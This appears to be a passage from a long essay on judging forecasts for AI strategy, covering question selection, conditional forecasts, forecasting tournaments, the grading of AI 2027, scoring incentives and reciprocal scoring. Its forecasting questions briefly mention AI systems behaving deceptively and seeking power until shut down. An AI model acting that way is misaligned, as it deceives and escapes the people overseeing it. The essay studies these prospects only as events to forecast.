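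Nine of the thirteen interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. One team member also compared 31 interview suggestions about alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) with the existing platform questions, and found that only two were already mostly or fully covered.

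However, "nine times as informative" compares very small numbers. The interview questions for 2030 averaged about 1.2 per cent of the maximum. The highest-scoring question reached 6.34 per cent, slightly below the invented example above. The question was whether, by 2050, AI systems will unintentionally kill more than a million people in a year without an effective global response. It was one of the two questions that the quick screening had rejected, so better questions may well remain among the 62 that were never fully rated.

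A single forecaster can also change the averages a lot. The best question for 2030, about administrative lockouts, scored 3.55 per cent, mostly because of one superforecaster. This forecaster gave the event a 0.5 per cent chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1 to 10 per cent if it happened. That answer alone scored 25 per cent of the maximum, although it would have scored only about 5 per cent on the Brier version. Without it, the question's average would be about 0.5 per cent, and the nine-fold advantage would shrink to about six-fold.

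The comparison also somewhat favored the interviews. The eight people who rated the questions had helped select those from the interviews, while the team chose the platform questions by their number of users. As McCaslin and colleagues point out, people on those platforms often forecast things because they are interesting in themselves. The result is decent evidence that people who look for informative questions find better ones than people who don't, but weaker evidence about whether interviews are the best way to find them.

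A more serious problem is that there is little evidence that people are accurate at conditional forecasts or at forecasts over several decades. The superforecasters often gave inconsistent answers at first, and their views were not very stable. Their average estimate of extinction risk was 0.25 per cent in July 2023 but 0.94 per cent when seven of the eight answered a follow-up survey in 2024, because two had roughly quadrupled their estimates. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or the exercise itself may explain the change. None of the questions had come due, so the forecasts could not be checked against outcomes.

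As of October 2026, none of the thirteen fully rated questions has reached its deadline, and the earliest deadlines are in 2030. An event could settle some of them sooner, but people may not agree that it has. For example, a question about deceptive AI resolves positively if, among other possibilities, a top laboratory reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively, and a published safety test might count as such a report. The earliest of the 75 questions is due in 2026, but checking one of its three conditions would require somebody to survey authors of highly cited mechanical engineering articles.

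In 2030 the team could ask the forecasters for new estimates and see whether they changed their minds as much as they had predicted. This would be a useful test of whether people can foresee their own reactions, but the new estimates would still be unscored opinions about 2100.

Some people would learn more from questions that take longer to resolve. A separate group of eleven worried experts, each of whom rated only some of the questions, found those resolving between 2040 and 2070 much more informative than those resolving by 2030, with averages of 5.9 and 0.63 per cent of the maximum (p = .043). A funder who uses only intermediate claims, which resolve within a few years, may therefore miss most of what would change these experts' minds.

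### Why a conditional forecast does not estimate an effect

McCaslin and colleagues did not ask interviewees whether the events in their trees cause anything. It could therefore be a mistake for a funder to pick the event that raises the estimated risk most and pay someone to prevent it.

Mask mandates show how badly the inference can fail. Suppose a city has a 30 per cent chance of a surge in infections next month. Officials will impose a mask mandate with 80 per cent probability if there is a surge, and 10 per cent if there isn't. Suppose also that a mandate cuts the chance of overcrowded hospitals by a fifth, whether or not there is a surge.

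| | Chance of overcrowding with a mandate | Chance of overcrowding without a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| If infections surge | 40% | 50% |
| If they do not surge | 4% | 5% |
| Correct forecast before anyone knows about the surge | 32% | 9% |

The forecaster who says "32 per cent if there is a mandate and 9 per cent if there isn't" is right, but a mayor who reads the difference as the effect of the mandate will conclude that masks cause hospitals to fill up. This confusion makes a helpful policy look dangerous, whereas in the example of the halt treaty that states sign only when relations are good, it makes a useless policy look helpful.

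One remedy is to add the common cause to the tree. If the tree first branches on whether infections surge, comparing the two forecasts within each branch shows the mandate's true benefit. But this works only for common causes that somebody has thought of, and there may be many when the policy is a treaty or a licensing law. Another remedy is to ask what would happen if officials decided by lottery, because the mandate would then not depend on the surge. But such a lottery will almost certainly never happen, so nobody can score the forecasts.

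In response to one of the institute's questions, superforecasters said that they would, on average, more than double their estimate of extinction risk if developers had to disable or destroy an expensive AI system because it had sought power. Their estimates rise because the shutdown, though presumably good in itself, would reveal that such systems exist. A law against shutting them down would not make anyone safer. A funder can use the value of information to choose which events to watch, but she needs other evidence to decide which ones to prevent.

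### When people divide the future differently

Using a shared tree also means assuming that people agree on which events matter and what they would mean. A researcher who expects one laboratory to pull far ahead may want to know which one. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy may find that question almost meaningless and ask about wages and institutions instead. If both fill in the same tree, at least one has to assign probabilities to branches she would not have included.

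In the interviews, the team began with fixed dates of 2030, 2050 and 2070, but let interviewees propose their own because these dates did not suit people who expected advanced AI soon. Some interviewees did not follow the format at all, and the team found their ideas much harder, and sometimes impossible, to turn into questions. Carlsmith also warns that people who disagree about one of his premises may be interpreting it differently.

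An identically worded event can mean different things to different forecasters. The table below shows the average answers of the superforecasters and the worried experts in the 2024 study. A factor of 2 means that a group would, on average, double its estimate of extinction risk if the event happened.

| Event | Superforecasters: change in risk | Superforecasters: share of maximum information | Experts: change in risk | Experts: share of maximum information |
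|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel or similar by 2030 | × 13.4 | 3.55% | × 1.9 | 1.26% |
| Virologists and biologists judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap by 2030 | × 1.9 | 1.37% | × 0.8 | 0.18% |
| Developers shut down a costly power-seeking AI system by 2050 | × 2.4 | 1.59% | × 1.4 | 3.00% |
| No aligned general AI system exists by 2070 | × 0.8 | 0.37% | × 1.5 | 14.71% |

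The last row is the most striking. The experts found this question more informative than any other, and the absence of an aligned system would make them more worried. The superforecasters would become slightly less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that they may have pictured a world with no general AI of any kind, while the experts presumably pictured one where such systems exist and are not aligned. If the event happened, the two groups would end up further apart. (Only four to six experts answered each question, so the exact figures are unreliable.)

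This is a good objection to building one tree for everybody, but people can share questions without sharing a tree. Each person can draw their own and state in advance how each answer would change their estimate. McCaslin and colleagues' second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much a question should reduce the disagreement between two people. It is negative if they should expect to disagree more once they know the answer. An event that both consider important can still have a low or negative value of discrimination, so a funder who wants to resolve a dispute should choose different questions from one who wants to inform a single forecaster.

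### Questions written and answered by language models

The interviews, question-writing and ratings took a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues suggested that language models might make parts of the process less laborious. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) have since automated some of it with a system in which AI agents search the web, write forecasting questions and later look up the answers (*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*).

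The system started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Agents drafted several questions from each text, and other agents added exact resolution criteria. Further agents then checked whether each question was worthwhile, unambiguous and possible to resolve automatically, and the system kept only those with top marks on all three. After it removed duplicates, 1,499 of 14,073 questions were left, all about events in late 2025. In January 2026, three copies of an agent looked up each answer, and a different model decided when they disagreed.

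The automated system's questions were fairly good. A human expert checked 100 of them and found that three should have been cancelled, which suggests a rate of about 4 per cent. Metaculus, where people write the questions, has historically cancelled about 8 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval for the automated system runs from 1.1 to 8.4 per cent, so it may be no better. The system also resolved four of the 100 questions wrongly. Outside forecasters who judged a different sample accepted about three quarters of the questions, and called 17 per cent trivial or uninteresting and 8 per cent flawed. Automation still saves a lot of time, because the human expert needed an average of 13 minutes to resolve a question, and at that rate the whole set would have taken about 325 hours.

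Bosse and colleagues also had language models forecast the answers. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, had a Brier score of 0.134, where lower is better. Giving every question a 29 per cent chance, the share that resolved yes, would have scored about 0.21. On a smaller set, splitting each question into subquestions improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132. This is direct evidence that decomposition can help a forecaster, although the gain is modest and may come partly from the extra research done for the subquestions. The questions also resolved within about three months, so the result is only weak evidence that decomposition would help with a six-step argument that runs to 2070.

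For AI strategy, choosing the questions is still the harder part. Bosse and colleagues wanted questions that would separate good forecasters from bad ones, and they did not check whether the questions were linked to a long-run conclusion. Because they relied on news, their questions also favoured current affairs over science and technology. A funder could have forecasters rate thousands of machine-written questions by their value of information, but at twenty minutes each, a thousand questions would take one person more than 330 hours. A language model could do the rating instead, but its scores would depend on the model's assumptions about how AI could cause a catastrophe, and a good forecasting record on court cases and hurricanes is weak evidence that those assumptions are right.

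## Whether near-term accuracy says anything about long-run judgement

People often trust a researcher's view of the distant future because her forecasts for the past year came true. This assumes that forecasting skill is stable, so that a good record reflects more than luck. It also assumes that the skill carries over from the topics in the record, such as elections or oil prices, to advanced AI, and from questions that resolve in months to questions that resolve in decades.

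A forecasting record can be real but weak evidence of long-run skill, because each premise may be only partly true and the weaknesses multiply. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a person's record correlates 0.7 with their skill on similar questions, that skill correlates 0.6 with skill on near-term AI questions, and skill on near-term AI questions correlates 0.5 with skill on questions about 2070. If nothing else links the record to long-run skill, the two correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. A funder who chose the top tenth of researchers by their records would then gain about 0.37 standard deviations of long-run skill, compared with 1.75 if the funder could observe that skill directly.

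The first premise has the best support. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a machine forecasting system, summarises earlier research finding that superforecasters consistently beat even the combined forecasts of a crowd. Superforecasters are rare, and subject-matter experts are often poor forecasters in their own area. But Muehlhauser points out that most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that identified superforecasters, were for only one to six months ahead. Superforecasters' records therefore provide little evidence about the third premise.

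### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tested the inference more directly in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. Participants went through four stages of deliberation, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and the organisers rewarded both accurate predictions and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. (They also used peer prediction, which scores people against one another's answers.)

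The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were nearly identical in accuracy. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts did much better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat either of two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend.

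The overall tie conceals differences between topics.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% for the actual result | 21.4% for the actual result | Higher than expected |
| AI score on MMLU (broad academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% | Higher than expected |
| AI score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | Higher than expected |
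| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | It did |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts on all six questions, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on the two climate technologies. Six questions are too few to show a general habit, but the pattern is a problem for the second premise. A cautious forecaster can build an excellent record in a field where little changes and then do badly in one where a lot does.

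The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### What a correlation near zero can show

Given this result, a funder cannot use the short-run scores to choose between the people who are worried about 2100 and the people who aren't. Short-run skill may still be related to long-run skill.

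Suppose the true risk is 3 per cent. Skilled forecasters all give estimates close to 3 per cent, while half of the unskilled ones give estimates near 0.1 per cent and the other half near 20 per cent. Short-run accuracy would then be an excellent guide to long-run accuracy, but it could still have no correlation with the estimates themselves, because the unskilled forecasters err in both directions. Better evidence that accuracy carries over to the long run would be that accurate forecasters agree with one another more than inaccurate ones do. Even that would be weak evidence, since the accurate forecasters might share a mistake.

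The test also had limited power. With 169 participants, it could easily have missed a true correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Noise in the accuracy scores could hide a larger one. If the scores correlate only 0.3 with those the same people would get on another 38 questions of the same kind, a correlation of 0.15 with the measured scores corresponds to about 0.27 with underlying skill. The institute had also recruited only people with some claim to expertise or forecasting ability, and correlations shrink when everyone in the sample is fairly good. The result is therefore little evidence on whether to prefer a superforecaster's view of 2100 to that of a random member of the public.

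A larger problem is that many of the questions were related. Suppose ten outcomes each have a probability of 0.6 on one worldview and 0.4 on another, and all ten happen. If the questions are independent, each outcome multiplies the odds in favour of the first worldview by 1.5. Together they shift the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and a reader who began undecided should be 98 per cent confident in the first worldview. But if all ten depend on much the same thing, such as how quickly language models improve, they may carry only as much information as two independent questions. The odds then shift by 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, and the reader should be 69 per cent confident.

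Even moderate correlation between questions greatly reduces how much independent evidence they provide. By a common approximation, *n* questions that all correlate ρ with one another are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is about 0.44, ten questions are equivalent to only two.

The same calculation works for the four AI outcomes in the tournament. If the average expert and the average superforecaster each represent a worldview, and the four questions are independent, the results favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If the four questions together provide only as much evidence as one, the ratio is about 2.8 to 1. The lower ratio is probably closer to the truth, because general progress in language models drove all four results.

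Even strong odds would concern only the speed of AI progress, which is one part of the risk. People who agree about the speed can still disagree about whether developers will keep the systems safe.

The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Experts put the probability at 9 per cent and superforecasters at 1 per cent. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

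### Forecasts over ten years or more

Testing the third premise requires long-range forecasts whose deadlines have already passed. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

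Philip Tetlock did, however, have some old forecasts to check. In 1988 and 1997, as a small side project to his study of expert political judgement, he had asked people about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and the last answers became available in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts of which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which would have their borders changed in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They chose things that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance.

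Specialists made more accurate forecasts than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also declined more slowly over twenty-five years on the topics where specialists had an advantage at five years, which gives some support to the third premise. These results also suggest that how well short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy depends on the topic, so a funder should ask for evidence from the field in question.

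The specialists' advantage depended partly on which events happened to occur. It grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, but disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war. They also list serious limitations, including small samples, crude measures of expertise and little time for forecasters to deliberate. Forecasting whether a country will build a bomb is also easier than forecasting what happens after AI systems surpass people, because there are earlier nuclear powers to learn from.

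Long-range forecasts may also require a skill that short-range ones don't test. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1 per cent each year, independently, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Some people add up the yearly risks and say 100 per cent, and others in effect average them and say 1 per cent. On questions about next year, people who make either mistake could score as well as people who calculate correctly.

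### The grading of *AI 2027*

A researcher can also put many dated predictions into a long-run argument and check them as the dates pass. *AI 2027* is the best-known example. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, published its own grades in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). For each quantitative prediction, it estimated how fast reality had moved relative to the scenario, and its overall estimate was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. It judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

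The scenario's specific predictions varied in accuracy. It predicted that AI systems' scores on a coding benchmark would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 per cent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding task that AI systems could complete was growing at either 104 or 66 per cent of the predicted pace. The original graph contained an error, so the figure depends on which of two curves is treated as the prediction.

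The overall figure also depends on how one combines the predictions. Averaging the fifteen individual predictions gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84. The AI Futures Project preferred to average by category, because seven of the fifteen concerned computing power. This is sensible, and having so many predictions on one subject is another example of the problem of related questions.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) graded the scenario again in the summer of 2026 and put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 per cent. It no longer counted some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Leaving them out is reasonable for measuring the current pace, but it means the higher figure is not entirely due to faster progress.

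It is less clear what we can learn about strategy from these grades. The scenario's strategic argument is roughly that AI companies will automate their own research, this will lead to superintelligence within about a year, developers may not know what goals their systems have, and competition will push them to continue anyway. Most of the grades concern the conditions for the first step, such as computing power, coding ability and revenue. They don't test whether automated research would speed up progress as much as it does in the scenario, because full automation hasn't happened. On alignment, one commenter on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objects that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong.

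A few graded items are closer to strategy, and the scenario did worse on them. It put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and its authors now think the lead is at most two months. The difference matters because a company with a long lead has time to pause, while one in a near tie may feel that it doesn't. The scenario also predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would be consolidating the country's AI projects, which the authors say has probably not happened. They also doubt its prediction that the leading American company would by then be protecting itself well against criminal groups and insiders. The largest quantitative error was about how much the public would worry about AI. The prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind seems roughly right. These are too few items for a verdict, but they are a reason not to treat good grades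 on revenue and coding as evidence that the political predictions are accurate.

*Situational Awareness*, an essay that predicted AGI by 2027, had a similar result when someone else graded it. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction, that open-source models would fade, bears on the essay's geopolitical argument.

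Even a model with mostly accurate parts can reach a badly wrong conclusion. Another comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of the "biological anchors" model, Ajeya Cotra's earlier estimate of when advanced AI would arrive. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, but she assumed algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year when the actual figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, the assumed rate compounds to a factor of 3.7 and the actual rate to about 243. She had said she was least sure of this input. A reader who had checked only spending and computing prices would have had good reason to trust the model's conclusion.

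### When rival views predict the same year

A funder who wants to tell which of two worldviews is more credible needs questions on which their predictions differ. A survey of forecasts for 2025 shows how hard such questions are to find. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict benchmark scores, risk levels, revenue and public concern. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was very close on two of the five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40 per cent and the actual score was 40.7. But forecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Only 58 per cent of the forecasters' 80 per cent confidence intervals for revenue contained the actual figure.

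People who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as well as people who expected this later. Their mean scores were −0.014 and +0.059 respectively, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). One reason is that people who agree about benchmarks can disagree about what they mean. Someone may expect AI systems to master every test quickly and still think they are decades away from doing a whole job. Epoch AI's example is the disagreement between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades.

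The comparison also left out most of the dispute, because ninety per cent of the respondents expected such machines by 2040 and even the "late" group contained few real sceptics. Cotra, whose long-run model had missed badly on algorithms, came third of the 421, but one year of related questions gives little reason to trust or distrust anyone's forecasts about 2070.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that asking people the same questions repeatedly, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does with experts, superforecasters and members of the public, may separate genuine changes of mind from noise. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If a track record can settle disagreement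 between experts, there is therefore a lot for it to settle.

So far the panel has mostly underestimated benchmark progress. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that this meant solving five of fifteen problems, so a few lucky solutions could account for much of the jump. In spring 2026, panellists forecast the longest software task that an AI system would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, with medians between 3 and 3.5 hours. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

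After these surprises, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports increases since the previous summer of 0.39 points for superforecasters and 0.20 for experts, on a ten-point scale. Superforecasters also expected AGI slightly earlier. Assuming it arrives before 2100, their median date was 2047, against 2050 for experts. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had been the more doubtful group. The two exercises had different participants and questions, but the change fits the view that readiness to revise is part of what makes a good forecaster. If so, superforecasters' current estimates may deserve more weight than their old ones, although benchmark surprises don't show which of them is right about the long run.

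The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the panel's most accurate forecasters and see what they believe about other topics. That would repeat the tournament's test with more questions. The comparison would be most informative if the institute chose the topics in advance, because with enough topics the best forecasters will look distinctive on some of them by chance.

### Research skill and strategic judgement

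Many influential people in AI strategy have no forecasting record, and readers trust them because they are good researchers. Neel Nanda argues that this is a mistake in *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*. Nanda works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and thinks audiences take his big-picture answers far too seriously.

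Nanda calls a research record weak evidence of strategic judgement in his summary and moderate evidence later on, but in either case far from sufficient. His main reason is that interpretability researchers get feedback from their experiments, which strategists mostly lack, and some people do excellent work with feedback but much worse work without it. Strategy also requires knowledge that technical research doesn't select for, such as which safety measures governments and companies would pay for. And a researcher's opinions often reflect those of the people she talks to most. Nanda gives more weight to ground-breaking work, especially by someone who has done it several times, though he notes that even this may not show an ability to tell which goals will matter.

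One reply is that the argument depends on the kind of research. Interpretability researchers get unusually fast feedback, whereas historians and political scientists spend their careers drawing conclusions from slow and incomplete evidence, which is closer to strategy. They do seem to get more relevant practice, but the same slow and incomplete evidence makes it harder to tell which of them are good at it.

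Another reply is that outsiders have nothing better to go on. A weak indicator is still better than choosing at random, so a reader who must defer to somebody may reasonably choose a good researcher. This supports ranking experts by the indicator, but it doesn't justify the reader's confidence in them. If every expert deserves less trust than she had thought, she can keep listening to the same people but should be less sure of what she believes.

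A third approach is to look for people who spotted an important problem years before others did. This is a kind of forecasting record on the right subject, though it can't be summarised in a Brier score. However, it is prone to selection bias. If 200 people each promote an unusual idea with a 2 per cent chance of proving important, about four of them will look prescient, and few people will remember the other 196. It therefore helps to check what else the person predicted at the time.

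### How prizes reward distorted forecasts

All of this assumes that forecasters report what they believe. A proper scoring rule gives them a reason to, but only if they care about the score itself, and in a contest they may care more about winning.

Suppose ten people all believe that an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and the best score wins a prize. If everyone says 70, they tie and each gets a tenth of the prize. If one of them says 100, she has a 70 per cent chance of winning alone, although her expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30. If the others copy her, one of them would do better to say zero, for a 30 per cent chance of winning alone. Nobody's forecast then matches their belief. The winner will look like a brilliant forecaster, but a funder who hires her for her record is selecting partly for recklessness.

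Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, describe this incentive in Metaculus tournaments, where only the top few places won money. They also found problems that affect honest forecasters. For example, a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 will, on average, worsen her score by answering any question whose true probability is between 20 and 80 per cent, even if she knows that probability exactly. She does better by sticking to easy questions, but a funder would rather hear about the uncertain ones.

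Adding up scores relative to other people creates a different problem by rewarding copying. Suppose two forecasters give an event 20 and 60 per cent, and a third announces their average, 40. If the event happens, her Brier score is 0.36 and theirs average 0.40. If it doesn't, hers is 0.16 and theirs average 0.20. She beats their average score either way without knowing anything about the question.

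Competition also discourages forecasters from explaining their reasoning. In a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize, the organisers began to require at least three comments from each participant. One top-ten forecaster described to Sempere and Lawsen commenting less over time after realising that it was better not to share. This is a loss for strategy research, where the explanation is often more useful than the forecast itself. The XPT's organisers partly addressed the problem by paying for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

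A funder can remove some of these incentives by giving everyone the same list of questions and paying in proportion to a proper score instead of by rank. Timing is harder to fix. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster on whether the US government would sue a large technology company by January 2025. The question could resolve yes at any time, which would earn a lot of points, but would probably take about five years to resolve no, by which time the forecaster expected not to care. Any question of the form "will this happen by 2050?" has the same bias, because people who say yes may be rewarded next year while people who say no have to wait until 2050.

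## Scoring judgements against other people's judgements

A forecaster who estimates AI risk by 2100 can find out within days how close her estimate is to other people's. Methods that score people this way are called peer prediction. In the simplest version, an organiser asks two people the same question separately and pays both if their answers match. If the question has an obvious true answer and they can't talk to each other, each will probably give it because she expects the other to.

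The economist John Maynard Keynes described the drawback in 1936 with an imaginary newspaper contest. Readers win by picking the faces that most other readers will pick, so a reader who wants the prize has to ignore her own taste. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites a theoretical result that paying people for matching answers gets them to report what is common knowledge, so a person who knows something unusual does better to leave it out.

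### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 the psychologist Dražen Prelec published a method that rewards unusual opinions if they turn out to be less unusual than people thought. In his Bayesian truth serum, each respondent chooses an answer and also predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. A respondent who chooses answer *k* gets the score

ln(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ) + *α* Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ).

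Here *x*ₖ is the share of people who chose *k*, *y*ₖ is the geometric average of everyone's predictions of that share, and *p*ⱼ is the respondent's own prediction of the share who chose *j*. The second part of the score, which is weighted by a positive number *α*, is zero if her predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise.

If 30 per cent of people choose an answer that everyone expected 15 per cent to choose, the first part of the score gives each of them ln(0.30/0.15), or about 0.69. If there are only two possible answers, the other 70 per cent each get ln(0.70/0.85), or about −0.19, even though they are the majority.

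An example shows why this rewards honesty. Many reviewers read a report that is equally likely to be weak or strong. If it is weak, 60 per cent of them will notice a serious flaw, and if it is strong, 20 per cent will wrongly think they have found one. A reviewer who finds a flaw should be 75 per cent sure that the report is weak, and expect half of the reviewers to report a flaw. But she knows that reviewers who found nothing will expect only a third to do so, which lowers the average prediction. She therefore expects her own answer to be more common than people predict. The table gives the expected value of the first part of the score if all the other reviewers are honest.

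| | Says "flawed" | Says "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who found a flaw | +0.11 | −0.19 |
| Reviewer who found none | −0.28 | +0.05 |

The calculation requires many respondents who start from the same beliefs, but strategy researchers often start from very different ones. The method also rewards honesty rather than accuracy. That would be useful if reviewers were tempted to flatter a funder, but it can also reward honest opinions that are wrong.

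### How reciprocal scoring works

Karger and colleagues wanted accurate answers as well as honest ones, so their method depends on who takes part. They call it reciprocal scoring, and it has four steps:

1. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records of accuracy.
2. She divides them into two groups that work independently.
3. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other group.
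4. The organiser pays each forecaster according to the squared distance between her prediction and that median, with more money for a smaller distance.

If a forecaster expects the other group to study the question carefully, her best guess at the group's median answer should be her best guess at the truth.

However, she may not expect that. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize only if all three give the same number. If they all say 500 million, they are in equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing only their own answer. But they are also in equilibrium if they all say zero, because anyone who did the modelling and answered 500 million instead would lose the prize.

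Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy equilibria with a few assumptions. Anna does the work whatever the others do. Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the tournament is like this, though not necessarily who, and the prize is worth the effort. Everyone also believes that careful work would lead the others to the same number. Bob and Charlie then can't win by saying zero, because at least one person won't say it.

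This argument relies on the rule that every answer must match. For practical use, Karger and colleagues recommend paying people by their distance from the other group's median, and one conscientious person has little effect on a median. If eleven of the twelve people in the other group copy a figure from the same web page, the best response is to copy it too. The practical version therefore seems to need something closer to a conscientious majority. A second model in the paper also predicts honest forecasts, but it assumes that everybody cares at least a little about the truth and that each person's information is unbiased.

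This kind of scoring can also discourage original ideas. If a forecaster has read an untranslated article that changes her mind, but thinks the other group has missed it, she should ignore it to get the best score. To address this, Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. But if each has only a 1 per cent chance, it is about 61 per cent, and anyone who finds the article still has to convince enough teammates to move the median. This is a serious limitation for strategy research, where the most valuable contribution may be an argument that nobody else has thought of.

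### Two tests of the method

*Reciprocal Scoring* reports two studies. It is a preprint from October 2021 and carries a notice that it has not had peer review.

In the first study, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, less than four weeks ahead. These included the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and new COVID-19 cases in India. The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. One group competed to be closest to the actual outcomes, with prizes awarded under a proper scoring rule. Another competed for the same prizes by trying to be closest to a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a control group could win them by lottery. The table shows errors in standard deviations relative to the control group's average, so lower numbers are better.

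| Group | People | Median error, central forecasts | Median error, full range of forecasts | Median time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On central forecasts, the group scored against outcomes and the group scored against superforecasters did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), and the group scored against superforecasters clearly beat the lottery group (p = 0.001). When forecasts of how high or low each quantity might go were included, the group scored against outcomes did slightly better than the group scored against superforecasters (p = 0.03).

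This is good evidence that people make an effort when they are scored against a panel they respect, but weaker evidence for using the method on questions about 2100. Each question came with a link to historical data, so the participants and the panel had the same sound starting point, and the panel was good at such questions. The superforecasters also had their own prizes for accuracy, so the study couldn't show whether two groups scored only against each other would settle for answers that took little effort.

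The second study did score two groups against each other. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records spent two weeks estimating COVID-19 deaths in the United States. They gave a baseline forecast and then a forecast for each of 13 policies (11 single measures and two bundles). They had to assume that the government introduced the policy immediately and that nothing else changed, so they were estimating a causal effect instead of making a conditional forecast.

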